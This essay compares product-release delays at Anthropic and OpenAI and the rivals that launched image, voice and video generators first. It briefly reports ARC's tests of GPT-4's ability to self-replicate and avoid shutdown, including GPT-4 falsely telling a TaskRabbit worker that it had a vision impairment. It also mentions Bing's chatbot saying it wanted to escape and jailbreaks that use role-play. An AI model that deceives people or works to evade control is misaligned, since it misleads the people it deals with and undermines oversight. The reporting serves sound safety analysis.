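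In 2025 he gave similar reasons to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic was unsure of the technology's safety properties because it was so new, and unsure whether it wanted to be the company that started a race. He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences" but had "set the culture of the company".

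Amodei talked mainly about the AI race when he appeared on the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said an early release might have started an arms race and left Anthropic too little time to build its systems safely. He estimated that the world had "gained a few months" from the decision. He also called the decision very expensive and said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI".

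These accounts are compatible, but the emphasis has changed. In 2023 Anthropic described a choice about research priorities, whereas by 2026 Amodei was describing a commercial sacrifice to hold off an arms race. After three years of competition, he is likely to remember the fear of a race more clearly than the other reasons, and the later version is also more flattering to the company.

Anthropic first gave its reason publicly six days before it launched Claude, when it had begun to look for customers. Amodei told Kamath that the decision was well documented, but the public documents are largely Anthropic's own and none dates from 2022.

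The research Anthropic published during the delay supports the safety explanation. The timing of the launch fits the fear of a race better than a need for more testing. Amodei told Kamath that Anthropic felt free to release Claude once another company had started the race, and nobody at Anthropic has named a safety test that Claude failed in the summer and had passed by March.

### Did the delay hold off a race?

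OpenAI started a race within months, so Anthropic's restraint at most delayed it. Amodei's estimate of a "few months" roughly matches the time between the summer of 2022 and ChatGPT's launch, but it holds only if the public would have taken to Claude as it did to ChatGPT. People might instead have been as indifferent to a chatbot from a little-known company as they were to Meta's BlenderBot 3.

The estimate also leaves out the unreleased Claude's effect on OpenAI. In November 2023 Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in autumn 2022. Three people who had worked there told them that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders ordered staff to launch a chatbot within weeks. Hao also told the story in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*.

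Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, reprinted by Inside Retail, gave a more detailed version in June 2026. According to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had been developing a "super-assistant" and had considered launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023. Co-founder John Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. In mid-November the rumours about Anthropic reached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out two weeks later.

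There is good evidence that OpenAI hurried. A New York Times report from February 2023, which the Khaleej Times reprinted as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, drew on interviews with current and former employees and described the same sudden order. It also reported that some executives feared rivals would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4.

The claim that Anthropic in particular caused the hurry is fairly strong but less certain. It relies on anonymous sources, some of whom may have talked to more than one of the reporters. OpenAI also had other reasons to launch early. It wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4, and Character.AI had already opened its chatbots to the public in September.

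Little evidence supports the more specific claim that someone at OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this led to ChatGPT. The claim circulated online as a guess, and one person who proposed it put its probability at only about 30 percent. Reuters mentions rumours but not a demonstration.

If the reports are right, whether Anthropic delayed the race depends on what its conduct is compared with. If Anthropic had launched a successful Claude in September 2022, the race would have started two or three months earlier than it did. If it had never built Claude, or if OpenAI had never heard about it, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release a chatbot, about three and a half months later than it did. Building Claude may therefore have sped up the race about as much as not releasing it slowed the race down, so it is unclear whether the world gained any time overall.

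### What the delay cost

Anthropic had much less money than Google, so losing an opportunity was a greater risk for it. In April 2022 it raised $580 million in a funding round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt 19 days before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so Anthropic lost its best-known backer shortly before OpenAI, its main competitor, became famous.

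The table compares the two companies' annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales projected over a year. The Anthropic figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the OpenAI figures in January 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's revenue as a multiple of Anthropic's |
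|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $87 million (January 2024) | $2 billion | 23 |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | $6 billion | 6 |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | More than $20 billion | More than 2 |

The companies count revenue differently. Reuters reported that Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay, including any share it passes on to cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts what is left after it pays Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. The true gap at the end of 2025 was therefore probably larger than the table suggests, although accounting differences can't explain a fall from 23 to about 2.

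Anthropic also had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, even as its revenue rose twelvefold, according to its draft IPO prospectus, as reported by Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

The loss looks largest among consumers. Anthropic did not regularly publish user numbers, and no reliable measure of its consumer share from 2023 to 2025 seems to exist, but Claude was clearly far behind ChatGPT. Amodei's remark about ceding the consumer lead goes against his company's interest by conceding that a competitor is ahead, but it also helps the company, because a larger sacrifice makes its restraint more impressive.

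Anthropic did much better with businesses. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of what companies spent on language models, up from 12 percent in 2023, and 54 percent of what they spent on models for coding. Menlo's estimate of OpenAI's overall share fell from 50 to 27 percent over the same period. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the exact shares deserve some caution. But Anthropic's revenue also grew much faster than OpenAI's in those years, which supports the general trend.

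The difference between the two markets roughly fits the research on first movers. A company that writes software with a language model can test several models on its own work and change supplier when a better one appears. Most chatbot users have less reason to compare and keep using the one they know. Consumers can still switch. In early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Claude became the most popular app in Apple's App Store in 16 countries and gained more than a million downloads a day, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*. Downloads do not always lead to lasting use, though, and ChatGPT remained far more popular.

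Anthropic's delay was only one reason for OpenAI's lead, because in 2022 OpenAI also had more staff, more money and Microsoft's data centres. If Anthropic had launched first, OpenAI could have responded within weeks, since it already had a suitable model and was developing a chat interface. Anthropic might have been famous for a few months and then lost the lead anyway. The gap of roughly $2 billion between the companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2023 is therefore close to an upper limit on what the delay had cost Anthropic in yearly sales by then, and the likely figure is much lower. Fame would also have made it easier for Anthropic to raise money for chips, but that benefit is harder to estimate.

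Anthropic's later success with businesses makes any lasting loss even harder to estimate. If it had had hundreds of millions of free users to serve, Anthropic might have had fewer chips and engineers for the coding tools that became its main strength. But success with consumers might equally have paid for those tools sooner. Reuters estimated that Anthropic took about three years to catch up with OpenAI, and dated the change to late 2025, when Anthropic updated Claude Code, a program that writes and edits software. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In late May, investors valued it above OpenAI for the first time.

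Anthropic's late start did not keep it from competing for the lead, and the first three years of the chatbot market did not determine which company would be worth more. Waiting may still have set Anthropic back, since even a company that overtakes its rival might have been further ahead had it released earlier.

### The delay as a costly signal

Any company can claim to care about safety, so outsiders learn more from an action that a careless company would find too expensive to copy. Political scientists call such an action a costly signal. In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to Anthropic.

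*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, describes four kinds of costly signals, which it defines as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through.

| Kind of signal | How the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It suffers if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
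| Sunk costs | It pays at the start and cannot recover the money | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | It keeps paying in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | It pays at the start but may earn the money back | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

Imbrie and colleagues counted the Claude delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up potential revenue for as long as it waited. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which had published a detailed system card for GPT-4. Safety researchers generally liked the card, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it as a signal. OpenAI did not publish similar safety tests for ChatGPT, presumably because many of its customers already used the underlying model. ChatGPT's success nevertheless pushed competitors to hurry. Imbrie and colleagues argued that by waiting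 until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked.

Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. According to The New York Times, Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI and praised a competitor while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis and later accused Altman of misleading other directors to try to remove her.

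On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic under Amodei's leadership, according to Reuters. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board. The paper was one grievance in a wider conflict over trust, but the directors did not cite it as their reason for dismissing him.

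For the question of whether restraint works, a more important weakness in the paper's argument is that a signal can influence only people who notice it, and Anthropic told the public nothing about the delay in 2022. By the time it disclosed the delay, ChatGPT had been out for more than three months, and Google and Microsoft had announced their own chatbots. More people probably learned of the delay from the boardroom dispute than from Anthropic's own statement.

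OpenAI's leaders did hear rumours in 2022, but apparently took them as a sign that Anthropic was about to launch. To prevent this, Anthropic could have announced that it had a chatbot and would not be the first to release one. But that would have shown every competitor that a company with 50 employees could build a good chatbot, and might have started the race that Anthropic feared. CSET makes the related general point that how a sender reveals a capability matters, as well as whether it does.

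The signal may have worked better on other audiences. Researchers deciding where to work, business customers and politicians could learn about the delay later and still take it into account. For them, the delay is evidence of the company's character, and Amodei's remark that it set Anthropic's culture suggests he values it partly for this reason. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves now, when a delay would put far more revenue at risk.

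### What Anthropic had promised

The 2022 decision also left some people believing that Anthropic had a policy of never pushing the public frontier forward. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly understood this to be the company's position. A writer who discussed strategy with Amodei in late October 2022 later described the same understanding in more detail, saying that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only the second-best ones, and would wait for others to raise the public standard before catching up.

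Anthropic's first releases were consistent with such a policy. Claude came out on the same day as GPT-4, which was more capable, and Claude 2, released in July 2023, was also less capable than GPT-4. The dispute became serious with Claude 3 in March 2024, which Anthropic presented as better than its competitors' models. Critics accused the company of breaking its word, or at least of letting investors and safety-minded recruits believe something false while it needed their help.

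Anthropic's defenders reply that it never made the promise. Some employees said that holding back had been a practical priority for a while but never a commitment. A participant in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. The company said no, and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. Other defenders argued that Claude 3 had barely advanced the frontier, because it did only slightly better than GPT-4 on most tests.

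The published record favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether it promised to release only second-best models. *Core views on AI safety* contains no such promise and argues against falling far behind the frontier, though it also says that Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But Amodei probably said something stronger in private than Anthropic was later willing to defend, since two people with no evident reason to invent the story came away with a similar impression of what the company intended. Their recollections do not show whether he misled them, changed his mind or expressed himself loosely.

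Those recollections are also some of the best outside support for Amodei's account of 2022. If the writer remembered the October conversation correctly, Amodei was already explaining Anthropic's restraint as a way to avoid a race about a month before ChatGPT came out.

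## OpenAI tests GPT-4 for six months or more before release

While Anthropic was keeping Claude private, OpenAI also had an unreleased model, GPT-4, which was more capable than Claude. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic launched Claude. In between, it launched ChatGPT on an older model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI said it had spent the months before release making GPT-4 safer. But some of that work was needed before anyone would have paid for the model, and OpenAI's partner Microsoft made GPT-4 available to the public before OpenAI did.

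### Six months or eight

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says the company had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August, a little over seven months before the 14 March release, but OpenAI has also used two other figures.

The first edition of the system card said OpenAI had spent eight months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". *GPT-4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect, quotes that sentence and interprets the period as August to March, which is eight months only if both August and March are counted in full. In the current edition, OpenAI changed "eight" to "six" and kept the rest of the phrase. A new footnote explains that some safety work began earlier, such as tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

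OpenAI also wrote on its product page that it had spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, told Fortune (Kahn, 2023) that OpenAI had spent about six months after pre-training on making the model safer and easier to use. The six-month figure therefore probably measures post-training, and the longer figure probably measures the whole time that OpenAI had a pre-trained GPT-4. OpenAI has not explained why it changed the number.

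Lowe's account also shows that the training completed in August was pre-training. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, described the next stage to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024. He said the first instruction-following versions of GPT-4 excited everyone at the company and sometimes gave amazing answers, but they also invented a lot of facts and produced some "pretty unhinged outputs", so the model was "clearly not quite ready for prime time".

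### What OpenAI did with the time

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for flaws in GPT-4, a practice known as red teaming. More than 50 took part, from fields including law, medicine, economics and cybersecurity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) described the role of specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI acknowledged that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of experts probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

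One tester connected GPT-4 to a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules, a program that plans chemical syntheses and a tool for checking what suppliers sell. GPT-4 used these tools to find compounds for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug, and the tester ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous substances.

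The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself.

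ARC got that result from earlier versions of GPT-4. It never had the final version, which solved problems better and could handle longer texts, and it could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. OpenAI's own staff tried to break the launch version on 10 March, four days before release.

The experts' findings helped OpenAI decide what to change in post-training. As with ChatGPT, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training made GPT-4 safer, but the model still gave harmful answers to some requests and refused some innocent ones. OpenAI therefore used a second copy of GPT-4 as a grader. The grader read each request and answer and used a written rubric to classify the answer as, for example, a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, harmful content or acceptable help. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful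 and for answering those known to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permissible ones that were as similar as possible, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

OpenAI used a similar method to reduce invented facts. GPT-4 answered a question, listed the errors in its answer, rewrote it without them and checked again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the original and corrected answers as training examples of worse and better replies.

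Examples from the system card and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show the effect on individual requests.

| Request | Early GPT-4 | GPT-4 around launch |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Gave an overview of the steps | Refused and offered help with something else |
| How to make a dangerous chemical at home | Gave instructions | Apologised and refused |
| Where to find cheap cigarettes | Refused, calling them illegal or harmful | Warned about smoking, then suggested discount and duty-free shops |

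By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. It followed company policy 29 percent more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. On a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out abuse, it produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. It also scored 19 percentage points higher on an internal test of factual accuracy.

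These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the extra months, because GPT-4 was also a more capable model with newer training. Comparisons between versions of GPT-4 are more informative. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, accuracy rose from about 30 percent in an earlier version to about 60 percent. The pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, so post-training accounts for most of the gain. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pre-trained model did just as well on average as the post-trained one.

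Post-training also widened the average gap between the model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy, from about one percentage point to about seven. Users could still get around the refusals, for instance by telling the model to play a character with extreme views.

### GPT-4 in Bing

On 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot that used an early version of the model. Microsoft at first opened the chatbot to a limited set of users (Fortune, 2023), who soon included Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Over two hours, the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. Roose wrote that the conversation had left him "deeply unsettled" (quoted in Mollman, 2023).

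OpenAI warned Microsoft against using the unreleased GPT-4 in a chatbot too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Dixit (2023) in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead and limited the chatbot's responses only after it had misbehaved. The same report, as carried by Lokmat Times, described a fear among Microsoft's staff that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing, which may help explain the hurry.

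Bing users in India had used a similar chatbot even earlier. Futurism found that people there were complaining about its behaviour on a Microsoft support forum by late November 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in 2023 that its Indian tests had used "earlier models". It is unclear from that statement whether GPT-4 was one of them.

Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had run the Indian test without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it learned of the strange behaviour. In the same article, reprinted by the NZ Herald, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used any OpenAI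 model and said that a predecessor of the board had approved the 2023 launch.

Microsoft later withdrew its denial about the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft confirmed using GPT-4 and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, discussed the episode in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think this model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to get used to following their safety procedures before the technology became more powerful.

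OpenAI's directors knew less about GPT-4 than its testers did. Nathan Labenz, one of the outside experts, wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the board did not know how easily people could get around the model's refusals and had not tried it before its early release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, says Altman did not tell the directors about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

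OpenAI delayed its own product but did not, and perhaps could not, delay Microsoft's. Microsoft had paid for the right to use OpenAI's models and wanted to challenge Google in search. For a few months, the public could use GPT-4 only through Microsoft's product, the version with the weakest safeguards.

### Was it a delay?

Schulman described the early versions of GPT-4 as erratic, so OpenAI did not have a finished product in August 2022 that it kept off the market for safety, although the dates alone can give that impression.

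It is also possible that OpenAI did not delay GPT-4 and later described ordinary product development as safety work. Lowe's phrase "safer and easier to use" could describe either, and much of the training served both purposes. Training a chatbot not to make things up, for example, helps law firms that need real case citations and also addresses concerns about misinformation. No public document shows that safety staff postponed an earlier launch date.

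Computing power may also have limited how early OpenAI could release GPT-4. At launch, the company capped the number of messages paying subscribers could send and warned that it expected a severe shortage of capacity. In the autumn of 2022 it would have had fewer chips, and from December it needed many of them for ChatGPT.

Still, some of the work went beyond what a company in a hurry would have done. OpenAI began hiring outside testers as soon as pre-training ended, and the testing covered whether the model could copy itself to new servers, which would not help sell it. Microsoft was less careful and used the model sooner, so the gap between the two companies gives a rough estimate of how much time OpenAI's caution added. OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks after the Bing launch and about three and a half months after the complaints in India. The added time is probably somewhere between the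 two, since the chatbot in India was a trial that Microsoft wasn't ready to sell.

GPT-4 also improved during those weeks, partly because OpenAI trained it on feedback from ChatGPT users, which did not exist before December. "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked Kahn. He argued that the safeguards were good enough for release.

### The forecasters' advice

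The GPT-4 system card gives another reason for the six months of work before launch, similar to Amodei's reason for holding back Claude. OpenAI was worried about "acceleration risk", the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring more powerful AI sooner.

To study the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's release would affect measurable signs of a race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than OpenAI had publicised GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor, would slow the race. These were forecasts, not formal recommendations, but they implied that a company worried about racing should do both.

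On 14 March, OpenAI released GPT-4 to subscribers and began admitting software developers, rather than waiting another six months. It promoted the launch with a livestreamed demonstration and a list of well-known business customers. OpenAI said it doubted the value of quiet publicity because recent experience, presumably ChatGPT's quiet launch, had taught it that a low-key launch may achieve little when a product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. It gave no reason for rejecting the longer delay.

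There are plausible reasons why OpenAI did not wait another six months. By March 2023 Microsoft had already launched its chatbot and Google had announced Bard, so a race was under way whatever OpenAI did with GPT-4. OpenAI also did not publish the size of the effects that the forecasters predicted, and a further delay might have slowed the race by only a few weeks. But OpenAI had started the race itself by launching ChatGPT, which used a weaker model, while it was still testing GPT-4. By then, holding back GPT-4 could do little to prevent a race.

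A separate OpenAI study of GPT-4's effects on international stability concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. The Chinese search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, two days after GPT-4's release, but it had announced that plan in early February, so ChatGPT is much more likely than GPT-4 to have prompted it.

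### What waiting cost

No competitor released a model as good as GPT-4 while OpenAI was working on it. Even GPT-3.5 was roughly level with the best language models other companies had described. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 scored 70.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. The best score OpenAI could find for an outside model tested in the same way was 70.7 percent, from a Google model that the public could not use.

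OpenAI also had ChatGPT, which won it the consumer market while it was testing GPT-4, so users who might have gone to a rival for lack of GPT-4 came to OpenAI anyway. Their conversations helped improve GPT-4, which Kahn thought could give OpenAI an advantage that rivals would find hard to match. The main loss was income from customers who would have paid more for the better model, but this was probably modest because OpenAI had only started charging for ChatGPT in February 2023 and didn't have enough chips to serve GPT-4 to everyone who wanted it.

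After the release, competitors needed about a year to catch up. The table gives the scores on MMLU that each developer reported.

| Model | Released | MMLU score | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 86.4% | |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 8 February 2024 | 90.0%, or 83.7% by the method used for GPT-4 | 11 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | 86.8% | Just under 12 months |

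Google had announced Gemini Ultra and its scores on 6 December 2023, almost nine months after GPT-4's release. Its 90.0 percent came from a method in which the model works through each question 32 times and usually gives the most common answer. GPT-4 reached 87.3 percent with that method in Google's test. Which model was ahead depends on the method used. Claude 3 Opus more clearly matched GPT-4, scoring slightly higher under the same conditions and much higher on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with 84.9 percent to GPT-4's 67.0.

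OpenAI had kept improving GPT-4 in the meantime. Schulman agreed with Patel in May 2024 that the current version was rated about 100 points above the original on a scale borrowed from chess, and he credited most of the gain to post-training. Claude 3 Opus nevertheless overtook the updated GPT-4 in late March 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The lead was narrow, and Patel remarked in May that no model since GPT-4 seemed significantly better.

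Chinese developers took longer. Baidu said in October 2023 that its Ernie 4.0 was in no way inferior to GPT-4, but offered little evidence. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 86.1 percent on MMLU in September 2024, close to GPT-4's original score. DeepSeek-V3 passed GPT-4's score that December with 88.5 percent, 21 months after GPT-4's release.

OpenAI could therefore have followed the forecasters' advice at less risk than it may have seemed at the time. A further six-month delay would have ended in mid-September 2023, almost three months before Google announced Gemini Ultra and nearly five before customers could use it. OpenAI would have lost half a year of GPT-4 sales, and Microsoft would probably have objected. But unless the delay had made its competitors faster, OpenAI would still have been first.

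## Image, voice and video generators that rivals shipped first, 2022 to 2024

Competitors were quicker to release image, voice and video generators than to match GPT-4. Between 2022 and 2024, OpenAI and Google showed several such models to the public but let few people use them, while other companies sold similar products. Most of those companies had started before the restraint began and would have launched anyway. The main exception is the Chinese company Kuaishou, which started its video generator, Kling, after OpenAI had shown one but not put it on sale.

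### Images: DALL-E 2 and Imagen

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It is a diffusion model, like most of the image generators that followed. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to millions of captioned pictures and teaching a network to remove it. The trained model makes a picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by the user's description.

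The model was usable from the start, but OpenAI put most people on a waiting list.

| 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | |
| Later that spring | About 1,000 more people each week | |
| 20 July | The first of 1 million people invited from the waiting list, with charges for heavier use | |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | 1.5 million users, 2 million images a day |
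| 3 November | Software developers too, for use in their own apps | 3 million users, 4 million images a day |

The September figures come from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and the November ones from OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). The window lasted almost six months.

OpenAI said it was opening DALL-E 2 slowly because of concerns about misuse, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022). When OpenAI (2022) dropped the waiting list, it cited safety work done during the delay, saying that its filters had become better at rejecting attempts to make sexual and violent pictures and that it had new ways to detect misuse.

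Cost was also a factor. Each picture takes computing power, and OpenAI paid for all of it until July, when it invited a million people. At 1,000 people a week, admitting that many would have taken 19 years. In its history of the release, OpenAI credited the introduction of prices with allowing it to admit more than a million users.

Google was more cautious. On 23 May 2022 it presented Imagen, whose pictures human raters preferred to DALL-E 2's in Google's own tests, both for quality and for matching the description. Google Research released neither the code nor a public demo, citing the risk of misuse. It was also concerned that the part of Imagen that interprets descriptions, which was trained on unfiltered web text, might have absorbed harmful stereotypes, so it would not release the model "without further safeguards in place", as 9to5Google quoted it. Apart from a limited demonstration,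 ordinary users could not try Imagen until October 2023, when Google began offering it in a trial version of its search engine.

### Midjourney and Stable Diffusion

Midjourney, a small San Francisco company, opened its image generator to the public on 12 July 2022. Users typed their requests into the chat service Discord. Analytics India Magazine reported that the first 25 pictures were free, after which users paid $10 a month for 200 pictures or $30 for unlimited pictures. In August its founder, David Holz, said the company was already profitable.

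Stability AI went further with Stable Diffusion. In the second week of August 2022, it gave the model to just over a thousand researchers (ETCentric, *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, 2022). Critics objected that it lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures, but Stability AI published the code and weights on 22 August. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, called this the crucial difference from DALL-E, because people could now run the model on their own computers and use it commercially. An ordinary gaming computer could run it because Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and converts the result to full size only at the end.

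OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion came out. Competition probably influenced the date, but OpenAI had begun admitting people in large numbers a month before Stable Diffusion's release. It had announced that step eight days after Midjourney opened, possibly by coincidence.

Neither Midjourney nor Stable Diffusion was developed because of DALL-E 2's waiting list. Midjourney had tested its first version with invited users by early 2022, before DALL-E 2 appeared. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, a team led by Patrick Esser and Robin Rombach built Stable Diffusion on their own earlier research. They had published that research in December 2021. The students who copied GPT-2, by contrast, did so because OpenAI was withholding it.

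Rivals may still have won users whom OpenAI had kept waiting. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022), a post on a programmer's blog, quoted a commenter amazed that DALL-E had "missed the boat" after starting with no equal. But DALL-E's users and daily output both doubled in the five weeks after the waiting list ended, even though Stable Diffusion was free. Many people evidently still wanted DALL-E, so the list had slowed OpenAI's growth somewhat that summer without destroying demand.

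By October 2022, Stability AI reported more than a million registered users on its website and over 200,000 developers who had downloaded or licensed its image model. Nobody can count the people who ran the model at home, so it is impossible to say which generator was most popular that autumn.

Releasing early did not protect Stability AI for long. It ran short of money, and its chief executive resigned in March 2024. Midjourney did better, with reported revenue of about $200 million in 2023. OpenAI put image generation into ChatGPT and recovered whatever it had lost. After it introduced a much better generator in March 2025, 130 million people made more than 700 million pictures in about a week. Few users had a strong reason to stay with the first image generator they tried.

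### Voices: Voice Engine and ElevenLabs

OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024. The model can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording and read any text aloud in that voice. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and was already using it for the preset voices in ChatGPT and in a speech service for developers, according to its announcement, quoted in FlowingData (2024). The company, however, held back permission to copy new voices.

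The evidence for a safety motive is also unusually specific. OpenAI had planned to offer the tool to as many as 100 developers through an application process. It cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and artists, a spokesperson told The Japan Times (2024). A chip shortage probably doesn't explain the cut, since OpenAI was already serving the same model to ChatGPT users and another 90 developers would have added little load.

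Voice cloning also posed a real danger. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls from a fake Joe Biden urging them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted. OpenAI later said it had meant its Voice Engine preview partly as a warning. Among other things, it wanted banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

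When the company previewed Voice Engine, it left open "whether and how to deploy" the technology at scale. It does not appear to have released Voice Engine generally since. By the end of 2025, it allowed approved business customers to create custom voices if the speaker had recorded a statement of consent.

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded in 2022 by Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski, released its first voice-cloning product in 2023, more than a year before OpenAI's preview. Analysts at the security company Pindrop concluded that someone had used ElevenLabs' software to make the fake Biden calls. OpenAI's caution could not have prevented the calls, and it did not take ElevenLabs' software off the market afterwards.

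| | ElevenLabs' annual recurring revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | About $25 million | |
| January 2024 | | $1.1 billion |
| October 2024 | $90 million | |
| January 2025 | | $3.3 billion |
| End of 2025 | $330 million to $350 million | |
| February 2026 | | $11 billion |
| May 2026 | More than $500 million | |
| November 2026 | $700 million | $22 billion |

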